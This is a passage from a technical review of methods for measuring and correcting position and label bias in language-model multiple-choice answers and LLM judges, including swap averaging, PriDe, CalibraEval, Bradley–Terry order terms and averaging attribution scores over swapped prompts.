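Cyclic shifts don't balance how often each option comes before another. In the four orders above, option 1 comes before option 2 three times, before option 3 twice and before option 4 once. Option 2 comes right after option 1 all three times. If reading option 1 makes option 2 look worse by comparison, the average keeps most of that effect.

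The imbalance matters even under the separable model if the researcher averages probabilities. Take three options, where the model prefers option 2 to option 1 by 0.5 on content and option 3 is so implausible that it can be ignored. Let the first position add 4 to a logit, the second 2 and the third nothing. The log-odds of option 1 over option 2 are then:

| Order | Log-odds of option 1 over option 2 | Probability of option 1 |
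|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −4.5 | 0.011 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0.549 |

Over the three cyclic shifts, averaging log-odds recovers the preference for option 2, but averaging probabilities or taking a majority vote puts option 1 ahead. Over all six orders, the average probability of option 1 falls to 0.461 and option 2 leads again, because for every order there is now another with options 1 and 2 swapped. Yu and colleagues' result that averaging probabilities preserves the preference ranking applies to two options, and this example shows that it doesn't extend to three options with cyclic shifts.

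A better set does not have to be larger. The orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132 also put every option in every position once, and each option comes before each other option in exactly two of them and directly before it in exactly one. Zheng and colleagues tried other sets that pair every option with every letter once and got results similar to those of the cyclic shifts. The choice of set therefore made little difference on average in their tests, though it could still matter for a particular question.

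Using random orders also takes little compute, but they are balanced only on average, and a few independent draws can repeat an order. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports five independently drawn orders for each of 3,000 questions, and for 23% of the questions two of the five were the same. Drawing without replacement avoids wasting runs on repeats.

### Why the biases cancel, and when they don't

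Yu and colleagues prove that averaging logits over a balanced set recovers the content preference exactly under the separable model. Their version of the model writes the logit of option $i$ in presentation $\pi$ as

$$z_i^{\pi} = \log m_i + c^{\pi} + b(k_\pi(i))$$

Here $m_i$ is the probability that option $i$ would get from content alone, and these probabilities sum to 1. The term $c^\pi$ raises or lowers all the letters equally in one presentation. The last term is the effect of the position $k_\pi(i)$ that option $i$ occupies. In an alphabetical list, this term includes the label effect.

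In a balanced set, each option spends the same share of presentations in each position. Averaging its logits therefore gives

$$s_i = \log m_i + \bar{c} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} b(k)$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c^\pi$. The last two terms are the same for every option, so they cancel when the researcher subtracts one option's average from another's:

$$s_i - s_j = \log\frac{m_i}{m_j}$$

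Applying softmax to the averages gives back the probabilities $m_i$. The researcher can average log-probabilities instead of logits, since within each presentation the two differ by the same amount for every letter.

The proof allows the position effect to differ between questions. Vardasbi and colleagues found judges that favoured the first response on some pairs and the second on others. Subtracting one estimated bias from every question would fail for such judges, but averaging within each question can still work as long as the content term stays the same across that question's presentations.

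To see what happens when it doesn't, Yu and colleagues add a term $e_i^\pi$ for whatever the separable model misses. It covers interactions between content and position, and changes in how the model reads an option next to different neighbours. Write $\bar{e}_i$ for its average over the presentations. The same subtraction now gives

$$s_i - s_j = \log\frac{m_i}{m_j} + \bar{e}_i - \bar{e}_j$$

If every average $\bar{e}_i$ is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the error in a log-odds gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. A true gap larger than $2\varepsilon$ therefore keeps its sign when measured, while a smaller one may be reversed. Likewise, a measured gap larger than $2\varepsilon$ has the same sign as the true gap. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.3, a measured gap of 0.8 would show which option the model prefers, but a gap of 0.5 would not. The bound applies to averages of logits or log-probabilities,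 but not necessarily to averages of probabilities.

Yu and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't estimate the size of these errors in trained models. It gives a guarantee only if a researcher can assume a value for $\varepsilon$. Large interactions in single presentations need not distort the average if they cancel, but even small ones can distort it if they always favour the same option.

Measuring $\varepsilon$ is difficult because an averaged interaction looks exactly like a content preference. In the earlier example, an attention head raises the short-term plan's letter only when that plan comes first. It adds 1 to the log-odds in presentations 1 and 3 and nothing in the other two. The average over all four rises by 0.5, just as it would if the model favored the short-term plan by an extra 0.5 in every position. No further analysis of these four log-odds can separate the two explanations.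 Whether the extra 0.5 should count as content is partly a matter of definition, since the head does respond to the option's content.

Comparing two balanced sets, such as the cyclic shifts and their reversals, partly tests the separable model. If the two sets yield different preferences, and variation between repeated runs doesn't explain the difference, the separable model is false for that question. Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence, because both can contain the same error.

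### Balanced orders for rubric scores

Judges also grade single texts against a rubric that describes what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this as a multiple-choice question whose options are the scores. For a five-point rubric they use ten orders: the five cyclic shifts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five cyclic shifts of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score then appears twice in every position. Because the reversed lists are included, for any two scores, each comes before the other in half of the orders. The orders don't balance which scores are adjacent, since 1 is only ever next to 2 or 5.

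Even detecting position bias requires balanced orders. If a judge gives mostly threes and fours, it will choose some positions more often when the scores are in their usual order, without having any position bias. Over the ten balanced orders, a judge that ignores position chooses each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives. On the SummEval summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

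Each score keeps its number when it moves, as in the average of presentations 1 and 4, so the procedure cancels the position effect but leaves any preference for a particular number. Xu and colleagues also fit a statistical model that adds a content term, a term for each score and a term for each position. Including the position terms significantly improved the fit in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This confirms that position has an effect, but it doesn't test whether the effects add together without interacting.

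The researchers then compared three ways of using ten runs on each text: the balanced orders, ten random orders, and the usual order repeated ten times. The average score from the balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than the average from the repeated order in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for judges with a strong bias. For GPT-OSS-20B on SummEval, the correlation was 0.083 higher. Repeating the usual order gave only 8% of the overall gain from the ten balanced orders, so most of the benefit came from changing the order rather than from running the judge more often. Three of the balanced orders gave 70% of the overall gain, and five gave 87%.

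Random orders did almost as well as balanced ones. The difference in correlation never exceeded 0.015, and in 10 of 12 cases it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that a few random orders are enough for most judges. That is reasonable for a correlation over hundreds of texts, where the remaining errors on individual texts largely average out, but less so for a single question. The fitted position effects for Gemma-3-27B have a standard deviation of 0.72 on the log-odds scale, so averaging logits over ten random orders would still leave a typical position error of about 0.23 in each option's average. Ten balanced orders would take the same amount of compute and, under the separable model, leave no position error.

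The order of the scores also affected which response scored highest. When the judges scored four responses to the same prompt, switching from the repeated order to the balanced average changed the top response on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because a judge that gives nearly the same whole number ten times often rates two responses equally, while averaging over different orders rarely produces ties.

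Balancing the order of one list does not correct for order effects in another list in the same prompt. When a judge scored several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, changing the order of the criteria shifted a criterion's average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, so Xu and colleagues had to balance that order separately.

### Questions that change when the options move

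Every version of swap averaging assumes that the options mean the same thing in every order. "None of the above" breaks this assumption. When it comes last, it is correct only if all the other options are wrong. If a swap moves it to second place, below one wrong option, it becomes true even when the correct answer is further down the list, so the question has two defensible answers. An option such as "both A and B" changes meaning when a swap assigns those letters to different texts. In either case, the content term differs between presentations, and the average mixes answers to different questions.

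Researchers usually handle options that refer to other options case by case. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, GPT-4o had written many questions with the correct answer in second place, so the researchers shuffled the options. They found 18 questions with options that referred to other options. When an option named others by letter, they left the whole question in its original order. When the last option was a version of "all of the above" or "none of the above", they kept it last and shuffled only the options before it. Keeping that option last preserves its meaning, but averaging then can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of coming last.

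## Estimating the bias and subtracting it, or training it away

Asking every question in several orders multiplies the compute by the number of orders. It takes less compute to measure the bias on a small sample of questions and remove it from the answers to the rest, which works if the bias is about the same on every question. Researchers have also fitted the bias as one term in a statistical model of many comparisons, and trained language models until the order of the options affected their choices less.

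### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) in 2023. It treats a label's probability as the product of a prior for that label and the model's belief in the option that the label names. If label $d_i$ names option $o_j$ when question $q$ has its options in order $I$, then

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, I) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\,P_{\text{content}}(o_j \mid q)$$

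where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the separable model again. The labels stay in alphabetical order, so the prior includes the position effect as well as the label effect.

Swap averaging matches scores by content, so the bias cancels. PriDe matches the same scores by label, so the content cancels and the bias remains. Over the $n$ cyclic shifts of a list, each label names every option once, and content therefore adds the same amount to every label's average log-probability. Applying softmax to those averages gives the prior:

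$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, I)\right)$$

The researcher does this for a small random sample of questions, perhaps 5% of the test, and averages the resulting priors. The model then answers each remaining question once, with the options in their usual order. The researcher divides each label's probability by its average prior and rescales the results to sum to 1.

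In the running example, the log-odds of the short-term plan were 2.3 in presentation 1, where it is labeled A, and −0.7 in presentation 2, where it is labeled B. The log-odds of "A" over "B" are therefore 2.3 and 0.7. Their average is 1.5, which equals the combined bias $P + T$ and corresponds to a prior of 0.818 for "A". Subtracting 1.5 from the 2.3 in presentation 1 gives the content preference of 0.8. Dividing the probabilities in presentation 1, 0.909 and 0.091, by the prior probabilities, 0.818 and 0.182, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same preference as probabilities of 0.690 and 0.310.

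Now suppose a later question has the same content preference of 0.8 but a bias of only 0.5. The model's log-odds are 1.3, and subtracting the prior of 1.5 gives −0.2, which reverses the preference. A single prior would therefore make some verdicts worse for judges like those Vardasbi and colleagues studied. PriDe also averages the sampled priors as probabilities, which adds another error when they vary. Two priors with log-odds of 0 and 3 average to a probability of 0.726, or log-odds of 0.98, whereas averaging the log-odds directly gives 1.5.

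With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs 1.15 runs per question on average, compared with 4 for cyclic shifts. Across 20 models, Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced the spread of recalls more than swap averaging did for the same compute, especially when compute was scarce. Priors estimated from 2% of the questions were similar to those from 20%. The priors also transferred reasonably well among MMLU's four subject areas and ARC, a science test, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, such as the humanities and ARC. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, as one would expect from a constant offset.

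PriDe has had mixed results on newer models. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* and measured how often a judge picked the same response in both orders. On MT-Bench, PriDe raised this consistency from 25.2% to 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 83.4% to 86.1% for Qwen3-32B. Even with PriDe, more than half of the Llama model's verdicts depended on the order.

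### CalibraEval

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024) argue in *CalibraEval* that the prior and the content belief may not simply multiply. Their method learns a function $g$ that turns the observed probability of a label into a corrected one, without assuming how the prior and the belief combine. It uses the fact that an unbiased judge would choose the same response in all four combinations of position and label.

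Those combinations are presentations 1 to 4, of which the method needs only three. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_4$ be the probabilities of "A" in presentations 1, 2 and 4. "A" means the short-term plan in presentations 1 and 4 and the long-term plan in presentation 2, so an unbiased judge would have $g(s_1) = g(s_4)$ and $g(s_1) + g(s_2) = 1$. CalibraEval minimises the following quantity, summed over many questions:

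$$[g(s_1) + g(s_2) - 1]^2 + [g(s_1) - g(s_4)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_1) - g(s_2)]^2$$

A function that always returned one half would satisfy both conditions but be useless. The last term, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5, discourages this by rewarding a difference between $g(s_1)$ and $g(s_2)$.

The function must also preserve order, so a higher observed probability of "A" never gets a lower corrected one. To ensure this, the algorithm sorts the observed probabilities and makes each corrected value a running total of positive steps, whose sizes it adjusts by gradient descent. It then fits a non-decreasing curve through the results to cover probabilities that didn't occur in the sample, and the whole procedure requires no answer key.

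When the position effect is strong, requiring $g$ to preserve order can force its output to one half. In the running example, the probability of "A" is 0.909 in presentation 1, 0.668 in presentation 2 and 0.574 in presentation 4. If $g$ gives 0.909 and 0.574 the same value, it must also give that value to 0.668, which lies between them. The other condition then forces that value to be one half. This happens because the bias adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "A" when "A" comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second, while $g$ has no information about position. With label bias alone, subtracting a constant would satisfy both conditions.

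Li and colleagues tested six models on three sets of paired responses. They measured agreement among the verdicts after swaps with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. The averages over the three sets were:

| Judge | No correction | "N/A" prompt | Random words | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
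| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 72.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval had the highest average for every model, but the comparison favours it. Its objective rewards agreement after swaps, and the researchers fitted $g$ on the whole test set they later used to measure agreement. Accuracy is a fairer test, and the gains in accuracy were small. On RewardBench, for example, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues ran CalibraEval on MT-Bench, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's consistency from 25.2% to 42.1%, slightly less than PriDe did, and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 83.4% to 79.1%.

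### Measuring the bias without content

If the bias doesn't depend on content, it should be possible to measure it without any. The "N/A" column in the table shows the results of an older technique that tries this, called contextual calibration. The researcher replaces both responses with "N/A", records the model's preference between the letters, and corrects the real verdicts for it. The correction lowered the average agreement of all six models. Using random words from the task's own texts instead of "N/A" helped the three least consistent models and hurt the other three.

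In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measure the bias in a similar way but use it to rearrange the test. They send a model thousands of prompts that tell it to choose one of several meaningless strings of letters, and they record the share $p_i$ of choices that go to each position. They then place each correct answer at random, with a probability proportional to $1/p_i$, so that it lands most often in the position the model chose least. They also remove the labels and tend to put the wrong option most similar to the answer far from it. The method requires an answer key, so it can't correct a preference between two plans when neither is right.

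Jeong and colleagues prove that a model that guesses by position alone scores at most $1/n$ on such a test. But placing the answers uniformly at random already gives such a model an expected score of exactly $1/n$. SCOPE's inverse placement lowers the score further if the model favours some positions, so it penalises a biased guesser more than an unbiased one. For example, if a model picks four positions with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected score is 19% under SCOPE and 25% under uniform placement.

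The main SCOPE experiment sent each prompt to a model five times. On 500 CommonsenseQA questions, SCOPE raised the number that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got right every time from 337 to 398, and the paper's combined score for consistent correct answers from 0.853 to 0.911. The number that the model got wrong every time also rose, from 34 to 59, and the number it got right at least three times out of five barely changed, from 419 to 417. Because all five runs used the same prompt, these results measure how stable the answers were under repetition, not how much they depended on order.

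A bias measured without content may differ from the bias with content for several reasons. The two would be equal under the separable model, but any interaction between content and position disappears when there is no content. The bias can also vary between questions, in which case one empty prompt can match only some of them. Finally, "N/A" is only a few characters long, while a judge normally compares responses of several hundred words, so the two choices may be very different tasks for the model. PriDe and CalibraEval partly avoid these problems by estimating the bias from real questions.

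### Fitting an order effect beside quality

When a judge compares many responses with one another, a researcher can estimate their quality and the judge's bias together. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each response $i$ a quality score $s_i$ and makes the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ equal to $s_i - s_j$. Statisticians added an order term to it in the 1970s. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this version with a separate order effect $b$ for each judge:

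$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

Here $a$ is +1 if response $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive $b$ means the judge favours the first response. In the usual layout, $b$ combines the effects of position and label.

If the judge compares one pair in only one order, the data determine only the sum $s_i - s_j + b$, and any value of $b$ fits. Showing the pair in both orders solves this, because half the difference between the two log-odds for the same response is $b$. Cai and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough when pairs share responses. Suppose a judge compares response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, with the response named first also shown first. The log-odds in favour of the first response are 1.1, 0.9 and −0.5. Adding the three values cancels the quality scores and leaves $3b = 1.5$, so $b$ is 0.5, even though the judge compared no pair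 in both orders.

In general, the comparisons must connect all the responses, and at least one closed loop of comparisons must have order effects that don't cancel. Order effects never cancel in a loop with an odd number of comparisons. A design fails if, for example, responses 1 and 3 always come first and the judge compares them only with responses 2 and 4, because raising the scores of 1 and 3 would then have the same effect as raising $b$.

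Estimating $b$ from loops requires the judge's preferences to follow a single quality scale. A judge who preferred 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 based on content would appear to have an order effect. Swapping each pair doesn't rely on this assumption, although the model still uses one order effect for all of a judge's pairs.

Fitting the order term also works better than averaging the probabilities from both orders and then fitting quality scores. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and $b$ is 2. After averaging, the log-odds are 0.45 for each pair of neighbours and 1.05 for the best response against the worst. No set of quality scores can produce these numbers, because the two smaller gaps would have to add up to 1.05, and they add up to 0.90.

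Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges, with the options shown in both orders. In one experiment they tried to predict human preferences from comparisons that were almost all in a single order. A fit that ignored order became much worse, while the fits with an order term remained stable. DIAL then uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared quality scores, since a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

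*BayesJudge* also estimates one order effect per judge, but it allows ties and models the error patterns of individual human raters. Each pair has its own preference $\theta$, and the judge has a bias $\beta$. The log-odds of the response listed first in the data over the one listed second are $2\theta + 2\beta$ in one presentation order and $2\theta - 2\beta$ in the other. In the running example, $2\theta$ is the content preference of 0.8 and $2\beta$ is the bias of 1.5. Because pairs don't share quality scores, *BayesJudge* can't separate $\theta$ from $\beta$ using the LLM verdicts alone unless the judge sees pairs in both orders.

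On the SummEval summaries, the estimates for three judges were all negative, which means that they favoured the summary shown second:

| Judge | Estimated $\beta$ | Shift in log-odds ($2\beta$) | Odds for the second of two equally good summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 110 to 1 |

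The range of plausible values for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero. The verdict counts support the ranking. GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary in both orders 273 times and the first in both orders 27 times. The sizes are less certain than the ranking, because the study had only verdicts and ran the judges at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. A judge that assigns the second summary a probability of 51% then gives the same verdict as one that assigns it 99%. The estimated $\beta$ therefore depends on what the statistical model assumes about the spread of preferences across pairs, and it doesn't directly measure a difference between the judge's logits.

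### Training and architecture

Training can reduce the bias in the model itself. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They have the model answer each question with the options in several orders, and they reward both correctness and agreement across the orders. They then compare each reward with the average across all the orders, so training does little to reinforce an answer that succeeds only in a favourable order. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 85.5% when it answered without reasoning first.

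Training used the ordinary layout, in which an option's letter and position change together, so the model remained somewhat sensitive to each. On JudgeBench, a harder set of response pairs, the trained model was consistent on 79.0% of pairs when only the letters changed, but on 45.5% when only the order changed.

Training can also work without an answer key. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) train a small number of added weights to reduce how much each option's log-probability varies when the options are reordered. A model could achieve zero variance by giving every option the same probability, so they also penalize uncertain answers. Their measure of bias, the variance of each option's probability, fell by 58% on average.

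Another option is to change the parts of the architecture that make order matter. In most language models, each token can draw information only from earlier tokens, and the model also encodes each token's position in the text, so moving an option changes both. PINE and RoToR, two designs that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues mention, alter the position numbers or the attention mask, which controls which tokens each token can draw on. If such a design treated the options exactly alike, the position effect would be zero by construction, but the letters could still matter. In the running example, the log-odds of the short-term plan would be 1.3 with the letter A and 0.3 with the letter B.

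The restriction to earlier tokens reduces the computation needed for swap averaging. The question comes before the options, so its activations are identical in every order. Guda and colleagues computed them once and reused them, which cut the number of tokens the model processed by up to 54.4%.

### Consequences for attribution

Subtracting an estimated bias corrects a model's scores but leaves the attribution scores for its log-odds unchanged. The estimated bias is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change the gradient of the log-odds. It also cancels out of the differences between outputs that integrated gradients and activation patching explain. In the earlier patching example, subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds of +2, −2 and +1 gives 0.5, −3.5 and −0.5, and the recovery is still three quarters.

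A PriDe correction doesn't change the gradients, so an attention head that always adds 1 to the logit of "A" keeps its attribution score even though the corrected log-odds no longer include its average effect. A researcher who reads the scores as reasons for preferring the short-term plan would still count that head. CalibraEval's function changes the gradients, but within one presentation it multiplies them all by the same slope, so the components' scores keep their relative sizes. An order term in a Bradley–Terry model has no effect on attributions either, because it describes the judge's verdicts without changing the judge's computation.

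Retraining does change the components and their attributions, but the new attributions explain the retrained model rather than the original. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues rewarded correct answers as well as consistent ones, so their training may have changed how the model assesses content as well as how it handles letters and positions. Even a method that rewards only consistency can change the weights that process content. If a head in the retrained model responds to a plan's time horizon, the researcher would have to test the original model to find out whether that head already did so.

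## Averaging attribution scores over swapped presentations

Subtracting a bias from a model's scores doesn't change its attributions, so researchers have to correct the attributions directly to remove the bias from them. One way is to compute attributions for several presentations of the same options, match them by content and average them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do this for the preference between short-term and long-term plans, swapping both the labels and the order.

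### From a pair of prompts to a score

Their model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model with 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. They chose it partly because it answers without first writing out its reasoning, which keeps the tokens of a clean and a corrupted prompt aligned. The questions come from two sets of 500 pairs of plans. One set mentions time explicitly, as the question about innovation does, while the other only implies it, for example by pairing "Firefighting and troubleshooting" with "Culture-building and capability development".

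The researchers start with presentation 1 as the clean prompt and presentation 3, its label-swapped counterpart, as the corrupted one. EAP-IG then gives each component $i$ a score for the logit of "A":

$$s_i^A = (a_i - a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_A\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the input vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the component's activations on them. Each component gets one score per token. The researchers average these scores over the tokens after the system prompt, which excludes the instruction tokens.

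Next they divide by the change in the same letter's logit between the two prompts:

$$\bar{s}_i^A = \frac{s_i^A}{z_A(x) - z_A(x')}$$

Dividing by the change in the logit puts all questions on a common scale, whether the logit moved by 1 or by 5. The division is unstable when the logit hardly moves, so those cases, about 2% of the data on average, are dropped.

The researchers then repeat these steps with the long-term plan first, using presentation 2 as the clean prompt and presentation 4 as the corrupted one. The short-term plan is now B, so they match the scores by content. With an asterisk for the second order, the two combined scores are

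$$\bar{s}_i^{\text{short}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{s}_i^{A} + \bar{s}_i^{B*}\big), \qquad \bar{s}_i^{\text{long}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{s}_i^{B} + \bar{s}_i^{A*}\big)$$

Finally, they average over the $N_v$ questions in each label scheme $v$ (one of the seven pairs of labels), and then over the schemes with equal weight:

$$\bar{s}_i^{\,c} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{v=1}^{7}\frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{n=1}^{N_v}\bar{s}_i^{\,c}(x_n^v)$$

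where $c$ is either "short" or "long". Two orders, a clean and a corrupted version of each, and seven schemes add up to 28 prompts per question.

The paper states that the averaging assumes the questions within a scheme are independent draws from one distribution and the seven schemes are equally informative. These assumptions concern sampling and weights. They don't rule out interactions between content and position or justify dividing the scores in each order before averaging them.

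### What each swap cancels

The attention heads from the earlier example show how the swaps work. Each head adds 1 to the logit of some letter, and the table gives its raw scores, before any division:

| The head adds 1 to | Short-term plan first: "A" in presentation 1 minus 3 | Long-term plan first: "B" in presentation 2 minus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the short-term plan's letter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
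| the letter A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the letter in first place | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| the short-term plan's letter, if that plan comes first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Swapping the labels cancels the constant label bias, so the head that always raises "A" scores zero. Flipping the order cancels the position effect, because a head that raises the letter of whichever option comes first will raise the short-term plan's letter in one order and the long-term plan's letter in the other. The head with an interaction keeps half its score, just as its effect remained after averaging log-odds.

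The seven label schemes guard against heads that might tie letters to plans only when the labels are "A" and "B". Averaging over the schemes shrinks such a head's score to a seventh but doesn't remove it. The average also can't show whether an effect occurs under every scheme, since it is 1 both when a head scores 1 under all seven and when it scores 7 under one and 0 under the rest.

The label swap also limits which components the scores can detect. The plans' texts are identical in the two prompts, so a component whose activation depends only on the plans' content has the same activation in both and scores zero, no matter how much the preference depends on that component. The pipeline finds components that help connect a plan with its letter.

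### Layer 24 and layers 31 to 35

The highest scores clustered in layers 21 to 35. Scores for attention heads peaked around layer 24, and scores for MLP neurons had a second peak in layers 31 to 35. The pattern was similar whether few or many of the top-scoring components were counted. The researchers suggest that the attention heads first gather information about time from the prompt and the later MLPs turn it into an answer.

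The evidence for particular components is much weaker than for these layers. The candidate set makes up about 0.125% of all components, yet no single component accounted for as much as 1% of the total attribution. The scores also had no natural gap separating important components from the rest. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say that some of the selected components may be artefacts of averaging over hundreds of prompt variations. They use the attribution scores only to narrow the search, partly because moving just the input vectors from one prompt to the other adds a second approximation on top of the gradient approximation.

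For causal claims, they rely on activation patching, which they ran on 71 pairs of longer, more formal prompts about investments. The attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect. Copying its corrupted activations into the clean run moved the log-odds about 56% of the way from the clean value to the corrupted one, and no other component exceeded 50%. The next largest effects came from the attention output of layer 21 and the MLPs of layers 35 and 31. The two methods therefore identify the same layers on two kinds of prompt, which is better evidence for those layers than attribution scores alone, although both experiments used the same model.

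### One logit or the difference between two

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used single logits for attribution so that they could separate promotion from inhibition. The log-odds between two letters rise by the same amount whether a component adds 1 to one letter's logit or subtracts 1 from the other's.

An attribution score for the difference between two logits can hide large effects on each one. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten visual concepts from an image classifier's activations on pictures of beagles. They used integrated gradients to explain the gap between the beagle logit and another breed's, then split each concept's contribution into its effect on each logit. For the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several concepts strongly raised both logits, so much of their effect cancelled in the difference.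 For the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, the same set of concepts favoured the beagle more clearly.

Scoring only the beagle logit would make these general dog-like features look useful for telling a beagle from a foxhound, while scoring only the difference between the two logits would make them look almost unused by the network. In a test on 202 pairs of classes, removing two concepts chosen by their scores for the difference changed that difference more than removing two random ones. The advantage over concepts chosen for their importance to a single class was clearest among concepts that favoured the other class.

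A researcher can get both measures by storing each component's scores for "A" and "B" separately. Gradients add, so the component's score for the log-odds of "A" over "B" is its score for "A" minus its score for "B". This works as long as the researcher subtracts the scores before dividing each by its own change in logit.

Whether single logits separate promotion from inhibition depends on the reference. Visser and colleagues measure contributions against the absence of all concepts, whereas the temporal-preference pipeline measures them against a prompt with the labels swapped. The table compares the two choices for presentation 1, with a neutral reference on which the component contributes nothing:

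| Component | "A", neutral reference | Log-odds, neutral reference | "A", labels swapped | Log-odds, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the short-term plan's letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracts 1 from the long-term plan's letter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds 1 to both letters in every prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to both letters if they run in alphabetical order | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

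The logit of "A" distinguishes a component that promotes the short-term plan from one that inhibits the long-term plan when the reference is neutral, but not when the reference is the label-swapped prompt, where "A" names the long-term plan. A component that inhibits the long-term plan lowers the logit of "A" in the swapped prompt, which gives the same change of 1 as raising it in the clean prompt. With this reference, single logits mainly add information about components that affect both letters, or one particular letter, differently in the two prompts.

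This affects how to read one of the study's findings. The short-term scores peaked at layer 24, in a few heads, while the long-term scores shifted towards layer 22 and spread over layers 22 to 26. The two sets of scores shared few of their very highest-scoring components, but the overlap grew as the researchers included more components. They interpret this as shared machinery for time with some specialised parts.

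Under the separable model, the two scores would be identical unless something raised or lowered both letters together. Exchanging the labels changes the logits of "A" and "B" by equal and opposite amounts. Each component's contribution changes in the same way, so the sign cancels in the division. The differences between the two profiles must therefore come from something else. One possibility is separate heads for short-term and long-term plans, if those heads also respond differently to particular letters. Another is a component like the one in the last row of the table, which would usually raise one score and lower the other without processing time.

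### Dividing before or after averaging

The pipeline divides each order's scores by that order's change in logit before averaging the two orders. The calculation below, which is not from the paper, applies the separable model to the paper's definitions to show when this matters. It assumes that each score equals the component's true contribution to the change in logit.

Suppose one component carries the whole content preference $d$ for the short-term plan and another carries the whole position effect $P$. When the short-term plan is first, exchanging the labels lowers the logit of "A" by $d + P$, because "A" moves from the short-term plan in first place to the long-term plan in second. When the long-term plan is first, the exchange lowers the logit of "B" by $d - P$, because "B" moves from the short-term plan in second place to the long-term plan in first. The label effect cancels in both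 cases because each change is measured on a single letter.

Without any division, the content component scores $d$ in both orders, and the position component scores $P$ in one order and $-P$ in the other. The averages are $d$ and 0, as they should be. Dividing first gives

$$\text{content: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{d+P} + \frac{d}{d-P}\right) = \frac{d^2}{d^2 - P^2}$$

$$\text{position: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P}{d+P} - \frac{P}{d-P}\right) = \frac{-P^2}{d^2 - P^2}$$

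The position component no longer cancels. With $d$ = 0.8, as in the running example, the scores are:

| Position effect | Component | Short-term plan first | Long-term plan first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ = 0.4 | content | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| $P$ = 0.4 | position | 0.33 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| $P$ = 1.0 | content | 0.44 | −4.00 | −1.78 |
| $P$ = 1.0 | position | 0.56 | 5.00 | 2.78 |

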